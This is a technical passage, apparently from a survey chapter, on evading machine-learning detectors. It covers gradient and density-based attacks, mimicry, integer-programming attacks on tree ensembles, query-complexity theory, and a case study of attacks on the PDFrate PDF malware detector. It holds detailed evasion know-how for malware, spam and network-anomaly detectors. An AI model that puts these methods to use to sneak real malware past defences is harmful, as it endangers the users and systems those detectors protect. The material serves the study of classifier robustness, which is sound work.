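With λ = 0, the density term disappears and the attack is pure gradient descent. This is the most direct path to a low score, but the descent may stop at a local minimum where the score is still positive, or reach a region where the surrogate had no training data and its score is a poor guide to the target's. Adding the density term moves the attack towards regions that benign examples occupy, where the surrogate is more reliable and scores tend to be negative. This path is less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

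As λ grows, the surrogate's score has less influence on the attack. At a very large λ, the attacker simply moves toward a concentration of benign examples, and the result approaches mimicry, which is why Biggio and colleagues call the density term the "mimicry component." Pure gradient descent and mimicry are thus the two ends of one range, although the density term responds to many benign examples at once and the mimicry attacker copies only one.

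Whether a value of λ is large depends on the scale of the scores. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues used the 50 nearest benign files and a bandwidth of 10. They set λ to the product of these two numbers, 500, so that the density term would be comparable in size to the score.

They first showed the effect on images by altering a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine labelled it a 7. With λ = 0, the classifier soon mislabelled the image, but the image looked only faintly like a 7. With λ = 10, the classifier's score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

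The PDF experiments used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With λ = 0 and full knowledge of the model, the attack almost always evaded linear support vector machines after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but only because the descent stopped on their flat score surface after a few steps, or before it began. With λ = 500, the attack became much more successful against neural networks and also improved against support vector machines with curved boundaries. It became less successful against linear ones, because it used additions on a detour when a direct descent would have worked better. The best λ therefore depends on the model type, so an attacker who knows the type has an advantage even before computing a gradient.

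The density term does not guarantee feature values that a real file could have. In one of Šrndić and Laskov's GD-KDE attacks, the calculation produced a file size of −426,760 bytes, a PDF version of −4, and an author's name that had length zero but contained eleven characters. Their software ignored the impossible values and built a file of 26,782 bytes with an eleven-character author's name.

### An example with six features

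A linear classifier with six yes-or-no features is small enough to follow both methods by hand. Suppose that the attacker can switch features on but not off, and that the score is

g = 2.0x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2x₃ − 0.3x₄ − 1.6x₅ − 2.2x₆ − 0.5,

where a positive score means malicious. The malicious input has features 1 and 2 on, so it scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0.

| Source of the changes | Features switched on | Changes | Score | Result |
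|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign input with features 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.9 | Detected |
| Benign input with features 3 to 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | −1.3 | Passes |
| True weights | 6, 5 | 2 | −0.8 | Passes |
| Surrogate that ranks the features 6, 3, 5, 4 | 6, 3, 5 | 3 | −1.0 | Passes |

Copying the benign input wastes changes on features 3 and 4, which barely affect the score, and fails when that input lacks feature 6. The attacker who knows the true weights switches on only the two features that lower the score most.

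The surrogate gives feature 3 too much weight, so an attacker who relies on it makes one extra change. The attacker may also stop too early, a risk the table does not show. After two changes, the true score is still 0.6, but the attacker sees only the surrogate's score. If the surrogate already labels the input benign at that point, an attacker who stops there will fail, so it is safer to go some way past the surrogate's boundary.

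A much cruder model would be enough to improve the mimicry attack. The two imitations differ only in feature 6, so any local model that gives feature 6 a negative weight will rank the successful imitation higher, regardless of its weights on the other five features.

The same numbers show the effect of λ. Suppose the attacker has the true score and the two benign inputs from the table, measures distance by the number of features that differ, sets h to 1 and may make only two changes. With λ = 0, F is lowest when the attacker switches on features 5 and 6, and the input passes with a score of −0.8. With λ = 100, F is lowest with features 4 and 5 instead, because both benign inputs have them and only one has feature 6. The score is then 1.1 and the attack fails. If the attacker may make four changes with λ = 100, they switch on all four features and end at the same point as the successful imitation.

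### Why gradients fail on decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by comparing features with thresholds, and its output stays the same until some feature crosses one. Three rules that vote by majority are enough to show what this does to a gradient. Suppose that each rule casts a vote for "malicious" under one condition:

- The file has fewer than five fonts.
- The file has fewer than three pages.
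- The file contains a script.

A malicious file with one font, one page and a script gets all three votes. Adding a second, third or fourth font changes nothing, and neither does adding a second page. A fifth font reduces the count to two votes, but the majority still classifies the file as malicious. The label changes only when the file also has a third page. The score is piecewise constant, meaning that it consists of flat regions separated by sudden jumps. It has no useful slope anywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

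Adding more trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous but does not remove them. Because the steps remain, Šrndić and Laskov ran GD-KDE on a support vector machine instead of a copy of PDFrate's forest. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the density term might still guide a search on models with stepped scores, since it has a slope even where the score is flat, but they left this to future work.

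Estimating the gradient by experiment does not solve the problem either. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested an attack called ZOO, which changes each feature slightly and measures how the model's output responds. One target was XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. They averaged the model's accuracy as the permitted change to each feature rose from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. On data about phishing websites, XGBoost was 98.1% accurate without an attack and averaged 98.0% under ZOO. It averaged 36.2% under a random search that kept whichever changes made the model's output worse.

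ZOO failed even though it used more queries than the random search. With 48 features, it used 980 queries at each size of change, compared with 150 for the random search, and taking ten times as many steps made no difference on the phishing data. On the study's four datasets, XGBoost averaged between 89% and 99.7% under ZOO, but between 30% and 46% under the random search.

Random forests were only partly protected. Their average under ZOO was 91.5% on the phishing data, down from an accuracy of 97.7% without an attack, and as low as 65% on another dataset. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the difference from XGBoost to the averaging of many trees, which makes the boundary smoother. The forest's trees were also deeper than XGBoost's on the phishing data, with up to 12 levels against 6, so a small change may have had more thresholds to cross. The figures come from single runs, and the attacks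 could produce combinations of values that no real website or network connection would have. The results are good evidence that gradient estimation can make a tree model look far safer than it is, but weaker evidence of how easily a real attacker could evade one.

### Searching the trees instead

An attacker who has the trees can read the thresholds directly. In the three-rule example, the number of fonts has to reach five and the number of pages three, so the attacker need not try values in between. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned this observation into a general method in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of every tree because they wanted to measure how fragile the models themselves were. They knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to alter PDF files.

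Their method looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It expresses the problem as a mixed integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For the three rules, let p_font, p_page and p_script be 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 if it does not. For the file to pass, at most one rule may vote "malicious", so

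p_font + p_page + p_script ≤ 1.

If the malware needs its script, p_script has to stay at 1, and the other two variables must be 0. An attacker who counts the fonts and pages added would minimise

4 × (1 − p_font) + 2 × (1 − p_page),

since reaching the thresholds takes four more fonts and two more pages. The answer is six additions.

Real ensembles need two further sets of constraints:

- **Consistent thresholds.** If another rule asks whether the file has fewer than ten fonts, its variable must be 1 whenever p_font is 1, because a file with fewer than five fonts also has fewer than ten.
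- **Consistent paths.** Each tree ends in a number of leaves, the end points that hold its possible outputs. Every leaf gets its own variable, and the constraints ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is active and that it agrees with the answers along the path to it. The outputs of the active leaves must then add up to a score on the other side of the boundary.

The attacker can add constraints for features that depend on one another, such as requiring that exactly one of several mutually exclusive features is on. The attacker then runs a general-purpose solver on the program, which divides the possibilities into cases and discards those that cannot improve on the best answer so far. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no smaller change would work.

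A search for an input that evades a tree ensemble may not finish in any reasonable time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding some input with the desired label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as a set of trees. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, the ensemble scores 13 if all are true, but a single false clause makes the score 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the puzzle.

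A faster method for larger models repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score furthest, until the label changes. To find that feature, the algorithm goes down each tree once, tracks which values would lead to each leaf, and abandons any branch that would require changing a second feature. This method does not guarantee the smallest change.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their methods on images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, using 100 images that all of the original models classified correctly. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, with error rates of 0.25% for 1,000 boosted trees and 0.20% for a random forest of 80 trees. They were also the easiest to evade by all four measures of distance. A support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared to be the hardest. The comparison somewhat favours that model and the neural network, because the researchers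 attacked both with approximate methods that may have missed smaller changes, while for the trees the solver found the smallest change that worked.

They also trained a boosted-tree model on more than 11 million altered images, generated with the faster method during training. The solver had still not finished with this hardened model after a day on a six-core machine. The hardened model was the most robust in the study by the number of pixels changed, but by the other three distance measures it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

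Later work mostly made the search faster. In 2019, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* still treated the integer program as the strongest attack by someone with full access to the model, but noted that it could take up to an hour per example. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) replaced it with a search over combinations of leaves. The attacker starts with an input that already has the wrong label and moves it closer to the original by changing the active leaf of one tree at a time. On a digit classifier with 2,000 boosted trees, this search took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the integer program, but the changes it found were about twice as large as the minimum.

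Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks that used only the classifier's answers, which gives some idea of how much access to the trees helps. Those attacks took 1.8 to 4.4 seconds and found changes 4 to 14 times the minimum. They tend to get stuck because they follow the jagged decision boundary in small steps, while an attacker who can read the leaves can jump across flat regions.

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that attacks on a given ensemble keep changing the same few features. In 10,000 altered examples from each of two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Their method identifies these features from the first attacks, holds the others fixed and removes the branches this makes unreachable. If the smaller search finds nothing, the attacker can search the full ensemble. The method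 made repeated attacks 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster. This speedup is for repeated attacks on one fixed ensemble and does not show that a separately trained surrogate would have the same weak features.

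## What theory says knowledge of the model is worth

An attacker who can read every tree in an ensemble can compute the smallest change that evades it. An attacker without that access has to rely on queries or a surrogate model instead. Theorists have partly worked out how much harder this makes evasion.

### Finding a cheap evasion by queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an evading input that costs nearly as little as possible. Earlier work had given the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, which they considered unrealistic. Their attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values and sees only the label. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels benign. There is also an ideal input b, such as the spam message that sells best, and the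 cost of using another input x instead is

a(x) = c₁|x₁ − b₁| + … + cₙ|xₙ − bₙ|,

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier labels benign. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") under a given set of cost functions if some algorithm always finds a benign-labeled input at that cost using a polynomial number of queries. The number of queries can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost of at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable. Both definitions require the attacker to find only one such input, not to reverse engineer the whole classifier.

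For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek get within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum:

1. Start from the malicious example and change one feature at a time to match the benign example, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature to find a point very close to the decision boundary.
3. From a point a known distance from the boundary, vary each of the other features until the label flips. A feature that has to move twice as far as another has half the weight.
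4. Change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

The last step works because the score and the cost are both sums over features, so spreading the change over several features never lowers the cost. In the toy spam filter from the first section, with equal costs, the best feature is "invoice". If fractional word counts were possible, adding 1.75 copies would lower the score from 7 to the threshold.

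Yes-or-no features make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a given feature can ever affect the label of a linear classifier. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if the other weights can add up to almost exactly the threshold, and checking this amounts to solving a known hard problem about sums of integers. The attacker can evade the classifier without solving it. If every change counts equally, the attacker can start from the known benign input and undo its differences from the ideal message wherever the label stays benign, then look for pairs of the remaining changes that a single other change could replace. When no such move remains, the input has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If an evading input with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes in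 the current input, so a replacement would still be available.

They tried this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which set their weights in different ways. The median cost was within 17% of the minimum in every setting, and the worst was 50% above it. An attacker who tried 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that flipped the label. The same algorithm worked on both filters, so the attacker needed to know that the filter was linear but not how it was trained.

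The guarantee does not hold without some such restriction on the target. Suppose that a classifier with yes-or-no features labels every input malicious except two, and the attacker has only the less useful of the two. Every other query returns "malicious" until the attacker finds the more useful one, and with only 30 features there are about a billion inputs to try. Lowd and Meek use this case to show that classifiers defined by arbitrary logical formulas are not in general ACRE learnable. A small decision tree can express the same rule, so knowing that the target is a decision tree does not give the attacker a comparable guarantee.

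### Classifiers with one convex class

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to the much larger family of classifiers whose malicious region or benign region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The family includes linear classifiers, for which both regions are convex, and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. The attacker knows that the target belongs to the family but not which member it is.

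Suppose first that the malicious region is convex and that the cost is the total amount of change, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature up or down as far as a cost of C allows. If the target labels every corner malicious, then by convexity the whole diamond is malicious, and no evasion costs C or less. If it labels any corner benign, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. Each round of queries therefore either raises the lower bound on the minimal cost or lowers the upper bound, and the attacker can narrow the gap between them by binary search.

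With 200 features, a diamond has 400 corners. If the cost of the known benign input is 1,024 times the initial lower bound, the attacker can get within 10% of the minimum in seven rounds, using at most 2,800 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version whose number of queries grows as L + √L × D, where L is the number of rounds and D is the number of features. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least D queries and at least L.

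In this search, the attacker only has to rule out evasions that require much smaller changes to the input than the best one found so far. The attacker never maps the boundary. Earlier work had shown that mapping a general convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

The attacker needs to know the family to rule out evasions that change the original input less. If the malicious region is not convex, it may surround a benign pocket between the corners of the diamond. The target then labels all 400 corners malicious, and the attacker wrongly concludes that nothing inside the diamond evades it. The search will still end with a working evasion, because it keeps only inputs that the target has labelled benign, but that evasion may change the original input far more than necessary. An attacker who is wrong about the family therefore cannot be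 sure that the change is close to the smallest possible.

The search method also depends on which region is convex. With a spherical anomaly detector, the benign region is convex, and it may touch the diamond on a face and miss every corner. For this case, Nelson and colleagues sample random points from the benign region and repeatedly cut away the part farther from the diamond's center. The number of queries grows as D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 200 features, D⁵ is 320 billion, so a polynomial guarantee can still be useless in practice. An attacker who does not know which region is convex can run both searches, and the total number of queries is the sum of the two.

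The way of measuring change can also remove the advantage. If the malicious region is convex and the cost is straight-line distance, any algorithm needs at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case to get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. For a factor of 2 and 202 features, the number in PDFrate, this is (4/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 trillion. An attacker content with slightly more than 14 times the minimum can go back to checking the 404 corners of the diamond. Even for an attacker who knows the family, then, finding a nearly minimal evasion may be out of reach when finding a much larger one is easy.

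### Exact imitation is hard, but close imitation may be easy

Imitating benign inputs can also be a hard computational problem, even if the attacker sends no queries. PAYL, a network anomaly detector, records how often each byte, or each sequence of n bytes (an n-gram), occurs in normal traffic. It flags packets whose frequencies differ too much from this profile. *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) studies attackers who re-encode an attack so that its byte statistics match those of normal traffic. The packets also have to carry the decoding key, so both the key and the encoded attack have to look normal.

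Fogla and Lee represent the detector as a finite automaton, a diagram of states with permitted bytes leading from one to the next. They ask whether there is a key for which the automaton accepts the key followed by the encoded attack. This problem is NP-complete, even for an encoding that substitutes one byte for another. Their proof uses the same kind of logic puzzle as Kantchelian and colleagues' proof for tree ensembles. Each variable becomes a byte that the key can encode in two ways, and each clause becomes a stretch of the automaton that the encoded bytes can cross only if the clause is true. For detectors that also record frequencies, Fogla and Lee argue more briefly that finding the best match should be at least as hard, and that getting within a fixed margin of it is also NP-hard.

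These are worst-case results. The proof uses an automaton built for the purpose, a chain with one section for every clause. The profile in PAYL's single-byte version is an automaton with only one state, so the proof does not show that this profile is hard to match. The attacker also does not need the best match, because PAYL tolerates deviations up to a threshold, which Fogla and Lee set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal packets. The attacker can also divide the attack among more packets and fill the remaining space with normal-looking bytes.

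In their experiments, good approximations were easy to find, although there were far too many keys to try them all. With 50 allowed byte values, a 64-byte key, the length they used for one of their encodings, has more than 10¹⁰⁸ possible values. For the single-byte detector, they wrote the search as an integer program, and a commercial solver came within 0.2% of the optimum in 6.5 seconds on average. For the version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes, they used hill climbing, which changes one position of the key at a time to whichever value most improves the match. With byte substitution, 25,000 steps took about ten minutes. The disguised attack evaded the single-byte detector with two 730-byte packets and the pair detector with three.

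Fogla and Lee's method is classifier-specific, although they compare it to mimicry. The attacker knows the detector's features and algorithm, builds a profile from a sample of normal traffic and minimises the distance to that profile. An anomaly detector's score is a distance from normal traffic, so for an attacker who knows how the detector measures distance, imitating normal traffic and lowering the score are the same calculation. An attacker who does not know this may imitate the wrong features. For example, the strings "abab" and "aabb" have the same byte frequencies but different byte pairs, so matching single-byte frequencies would not be enough to fool a detector that uses byte pairs.

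### What a surrogate's gradient is worth

An attacker with a surrogate but no queries has to hope that a direction that lowers the surrogate's score also lowers the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of the effect carries over. They measure success by the target's loss, which they define so that it rises by one point whenever the score of a malicious input falls by one. Let v be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input x, and u the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same point. For a small change δ,

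target's loss at x + δ ≈ target's loss at x + δ · v,

where δ · v multiplies the change in each feature by the target's slope for that feature and adds up the results.

The attacker cannot see v and so takes a step of length ε along u, which means that δ = εu/‖u‖. The rise in the target's loss is then approximately

ε(u · v)/‖u‖ = ε‖v‖ cos θ,

because u · v equals ‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. An attacker who has the target itself can set u equal to v. The cosine is then 1 and the rise is ε‖v‖, the most that any step of this length can achieve to first order.

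Suppose that the target's gradient has length 4, the step has length 0.5 and the malicious input scores 0.8 above the threshold.

| Cosine | Angle | Rise in the target's loss | Score after the step, relative to the threshold | Step needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.2 | +0.6 | 2.0 |

The attacker with a cosine of 0.5 still evades the classifier, but the one with a cosine of 0.1 fails and would need a step ten times as long as an attacker who has the target model. Even so, 0.1 is better than chance when there are many features. Two random directions in a space of 784 features, the number of pixels in a small digit image, usually have a cosine of only a few hundredths.

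This gives a measure of what knowing the model type is worth, because the step needed is inversely proportional to the cosine. If a surrogate of the wrong type has a cosine of 0.4 and one of the right type has 0.5, knowing the type shortens the step by a fifth. If both have a cosine of 0.5, knowing the type makes no difference. The formula does not determine which case is typical, because the cosine depends on the models, the data and the input.

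The size of the target's gradient multiplies the effect of any surrogate. If the gradient in the example had length 40, a cosine of 0.1 would produce a rise of 2.0, as much as an attacker with full knowledge achieved against the original target. Demontis and colleagues expect smaller gradients in less complex models, such as those trained with strong regularisation, which penalises large weights. They caution against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. One reason for caution is that multiplying a model's score by ten makes its gradient ten times as large without moving its decision boundary.

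The surrogate's complexity also affects how well an attack transfers. The formula describes one short step, while a gradient attack takes many and may stop at a local peak of the surrogate's loss. A very flexible surrogate has an uneven loss surface, and training it on another sample from the same source can move the peaks. A peak caused by the particular files in the surrogate's training data may not exist in the target. Demontis and colleagues measure this instability as the variance of the loss across training sets. Simpler surrogates have smoother, more stable loss surfaces, and attacks built on them transferred better on average in their evasion experiments.

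Copying the target's type as faithfully as possible may therefore be a poor strategy. If the target is very flexible, a simpler surrogate of another type may give the attacker more reliable directions. Demontis and colleagues note that an attack through a smooth surrogate can even do better than a gradient attack on the target itself, because the gradient attack may get stuck. The limit of ε‖v‖ doesn't rule this out, since it holds only for a single small step.

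The cosine also applies only to limits on straight-line distance. If the limit is on the total change across features, the best small step puts all the change into the feature with the surrogate's steepest slope, as in Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers. The result then depends on the target's slope for that one feature, so a surrogate that identifies the right feature works as well as the target itself, however inaccurate its other slopes are.

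### Assumptions that real targets break

Most of these results rely on features that can change by any amount. Nelson and colleagues' search has to place each corner of the diamond at an exact distance, and a gradient step may add 0.2 to an Android permission that can only be 0 or 1. When Demontis and colleagues attack an Android malware detector, they count whole features and allow only additions. With such features, the slope at 0 may poorly predict the effect of switching a feature to 1, unless the target is linear or nearly linear.

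The theory also defines queries and costs in feature space, although Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that inverting feature extraction is generally difficult. Their cost function can preserve a feature that the attack needs by assigning an infinite cost to changing it. However, it adds up a separate cost for each feature, so it cannot represent a rule that two features must change together for the file to work.

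The transfer formula predicts that a small step will have no effect on a random forest, because the forest's score has no useful slope. Demontis and colleagues leave forests out of their full-knowledge gradient attacks and attack them only with examples crafted against other models. Results that rely on convexity do not help either, because the region a forest classifies as malicious can consist of many separate boxes. None of these results measures how much it helps an attacker who lacks the trees to know that the target is a forest.

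Finally, the theory measures the value of knowledge by the queries or changes it saves, and some attackers have little need to save either. Lowd and Meek point out that if every input is equally acceptable to the attacker, no queries are needed, because the attacker can use the benign example already in hand. A malware example would also have to carry the malicious code, but the attacker may not care how many other features change. The first-order formula is of little use to such an attacker, because a mimicry attack that replaces most of the editable features at once ends far from the original input, where the gradient at the starting point may no longer predict the score.

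## A direct comparison on a deployed PDF malware detector

Šrndić and Laskov ran mimicry and GD-KDE attacks against PDFrate while it was running online. Every attack started from the same malicious files and could edit the same features. The attackers differed in whether they had the original training data and whether they knew the model type.

### The detector and the files

PDFrate computes its features from a file's raw bytes, without interpreting the document as a PDF reader would. The service ran three random forests, each trained on a different collection of files. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the one trained on Contagio, a public collection for malware researchers, because they needed the training files to simulate an attacker who has them. PDFrate's operators did not retrain this forest periodically, which kept the results comparable across attacks but made it an easier target than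 a detector that changes.

Šrndić and Laskov altered files by adding decoy content that PDFrate counts but PDF readers ignore. This let them change 68 of PDFrate's 202 features without touching the malicious code. They submitted every file to Wepawet, a separate analysis service, before and after the changes, and none of the files had stopped working.

The attacks started from 100 malicious files, a number chosen to limit the load on the service. The files came from PDFrate's training data, so the forest had already learned to recognise them, and 97 scored 100%. Šrndić and Laskov expected this to make evasion harder than with new malware.

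Attackers without the original training data used a surrogate set of the same size, made up of about 5,000 malicious files uploaded to the virus-scanning service VirusTotal in March 2012 and 5,000 benign files found through web searches. The surrogate set was a poor substitute. A support vector machine trained on it was 99.5% accurate on files from the same set but only 61% accurate on the Contagio files, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker who has only the surrogate data cannot discover this problem. A support vector machine trained on the Contagio files was 98.5% accurate on the surrogate set.

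### Scores before and after the attacks

The table gives the median PDFrate score of the 100 files after each attack.

| Scenario | Local model | Data | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Support vector machine | Surrogate | Mimicry | About 42% |
| F | Support vector machine | Surrogate | GD-KDE | About 34% |
| FC | Random forest | Surrogate | Mimicry | 37% |
| FT | Support vector machine | Original | Mimicry | Between 28% and 42% |
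| FT | Support vector machine | Original | GD-KDE | 29% |
| FTC | Random forest | Original | Mimicry | 28% |

PDFrate reports a score and lets the user choose the threshold. At a 50% threshold, about three quarters or more of the files would pass in every attack except mimicry in scenario F. A defender could lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. Šrndić and Laskov tested this on 1,051 benign files that were not in the training data, and the false-positive rate rose to 7% for the mimicry attack in FTC.

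### How much the model type added to mimicry

An attacker who moves from F to FC learns the model type, software package and hyperparameters, and the median mimicry score falls by about five points, from about 42% to 37%. Moving from FC to FTC adds the original training data and lowers the median by about nine more points, to 28%. Šrndić and Laskov therefore rank the training data above the classifier in value to the attacker. The second drop could come from the attacker's more accurate copy of the forest, from imitating benign files that the real forest has learned to classify as benign, or both, but the study does not separate these effects.

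The ranking depends on the measure. In *When a Tree Falls*, PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou (2016), repeated the attacks with the published code and the same files and got closely matching results. They counted how many of the 100 files fell in each score range, which gives the evasion rate at two thresholds.

| Scenario and attack | Files scoring below 50% | Files scoring 25% or less |
|---|---|---|
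| F, mimicry | 72 | 2 |
| FC, mimicry | 85 | 7 |
| FT, mimicry | 74 | 10 |
| FTC, mimicry | 95 | 33 |
| F, GD-KDE | 99 | 7 |
| FT, GD-KDE | 99 | 4 |

At the 50% threshold, an attacker who knows the classifier gets 13 more mimicry files past the detector with surrogate data and 21 more with the original data. An attacker who has the original data instead of surrogate data gets only 2 more past it with a support vector machine as the local model and 10 more with a random forest. Knowing the classifier therefore matters more at this threshold than having the original data, although the medians suggest the opposite.

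At the 25% threshold, knowing the classifier and having the original data help the attacker about equally, and each helps more when combined with the other. Knowing the classifier adds 5 files without the data and 23 with it, while having the data adds 8 files without knowledge of the classifier and 26 with it. Each count comes from a single run of 100 files, so differences of a few files could be chance, but differences of more than 20 are less likely to be.

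Smutz and Stavrou also submitted the FTC mimicry files to another of PDFrate's forests, trained on more than 100,000 documents from a university network. This forest used the same features and algorithm, but the attacker had prepared the files with the wrong training data. Only 7 of the 100 files scored 25% or less, down from 33. The result almost matches FC, in which the attacker also has the right type of model and the wrong data.

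Both pairs of researchers consider knowledge of the features more important than knowledge of either the training data or the classifier. This is plausible, but neither pair measured it, because every attacker in these experiments knew the features. Šrndić and Laskov also conclude that even a little knowledge of the features can be enough for an attack. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) used their access to PDFrate's source code to check what the attackers had missed. None of the 67 undisclosed features was among the 20 most important, and only 14 were among the top 100. The attackers could therefore compute all the features that mattered most, although they could not edit all of them.

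### A gradient attack on the wrong type of model

The GD-KDE attacker computed changes against a support vector machine, although the target was a random forest. The attack still beat mimicry in scenario F, with a lower median score of about 34%, compared with 42% for mimicry. Šrndić and Laskov present this as evidence that GD-KDE is superior to mimicry. It doesn't show that knowing the target's type helps, because the GD-KDE attacker did not know it.

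GD-KDE's advantage over mimicry also depends on the threshold. At 50%, 99 of its 100 files evaded detection in both F and FT, compared with 72 and 74 for mimicry. At 25%, 7 GD-KDE files evaded detection in F, compared with 2 for mimicry, but only 4 did in FT, compared with 10 for mimicry. More than 90 of the GD-KDE files scored between 25% and 50% in each scenario. Mimicry scores were more spread out, so more files were detected at the 50% threshold and, in FTC, many more evaded detection at 25%.

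The pattern of changes may explain the difference. In FT, GD-KDE changed the same 45 or so features in almost every file. Mimicry's changes in FTC varied more from file to file, as one would expect when each file imitates a different benign document. An attack that changes every file in much the same way would tend to produce similar scores.

GD-KDE did surprisingly well in scenario F, given how poor its surrogate was. Before the attack, the surrogate, a support vector machine, labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files benign, while PDFrate labelled none benign. Šrndić and Laskov write that such a poor approximation strongly affects GD-KDE. On PDFrate, however, replacing the surrogate data with the original data lowered the median by only about five points and made no difference at the 50% threshold.

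One possible reason is that GD-KDE's density term drew files towards benign examples even where the surrogate's score was misleading. If so, some of GD-KDE's success in F came from imitating benign files. Šrndić and Laskov report no run without the density term, so their results cannot show whether this happened. Biggio and colleagues did run the attack without it in their earlier PDF experiments, and a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as the real model. But those attackers knew the target's type and had data from the same source as the defender's.

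### The attack that the study could not run

In FC and FTC, the attacker used knowledge of the true model type only to choose which of the 30 finished versions of each file to submit. The differences between F and FC and between FT and FTC therefore measure the value of better selection, which is probably only part of the value of knowing the model type.

A later study, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), also uses imitation but relies more on the target classifier. In its attack, Mimicry+, the attacker imitates the 30 benign files that the target classifier considers most benign, instead of 30 chosen at random. The attacker also discards any altered files that no longer work, then uses the target classifier to choose the best of the rest.

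An attacker who knows the model type can also still use every method open to one who does not. Nothing prevents the FC attacker from training a support vector machine and running GD-KDE on it. The value of the type should therefore be judged by comparing the best attack available with it and the best available without it:

- With surrogate data, the best median without the type is 34%, from GD-KDE. Mimicry with the right type reaches only 37%, so knowing the type brings no improvement.
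- With the original data, the best median without the type is 29%, from GD-KDE, and the best with it is 28%, from mimicry.
- With the original data and a threshold of 25%, the best attack without the type gets 10 files through and the best with it gets 33.

Knowing the type thus made a large difference only to an attacker who had the training data and needed very low scores. These figures are a minimum, because the study included no attack designed for a random forest. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that they were unable to design an optimal one.

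Kantchelian and colleagues published such a method the following year, but they tested it on handwritten digits. Their integer program could in principle be adapted to PDFrate. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* points out that it can minimise any linear objective, so an attacker could give more weight to changes in features that are harder to edit. The attacker would still have to turn the computed feature values into a working PDF, and PDFrate's features affect one another. Adding an author's name, for example, makes the file larger, which changes the relative positions of other items in it. An exact optimum for the forest might therefore lose much of its advantage in the finished file. EvadeML, a later attack on PDFrate, needed no local copy because it queried a classifier during the search.

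### What the attacker's own copy predicted

Šrndić and Laskov also compared PDFrate's scores for the mimicry files with those of the attacker's local forest.

| Scenario | Training data of the local forest | Median local score | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | Surrogate | About 18% | 37% |
| FTC | Original | 29% | 28% |

The attacker in FC had the right algorithm, software and hyperparameters, but still underestimated the real score by about half. If PDFrate's threshold had been 25%, this attacker would have expected most of the files to pass, but most would have failed. The attacker probably made the estimate worse by picking the version with the lowest local score out of 30, which favours versions that the local forest happens to score too low.

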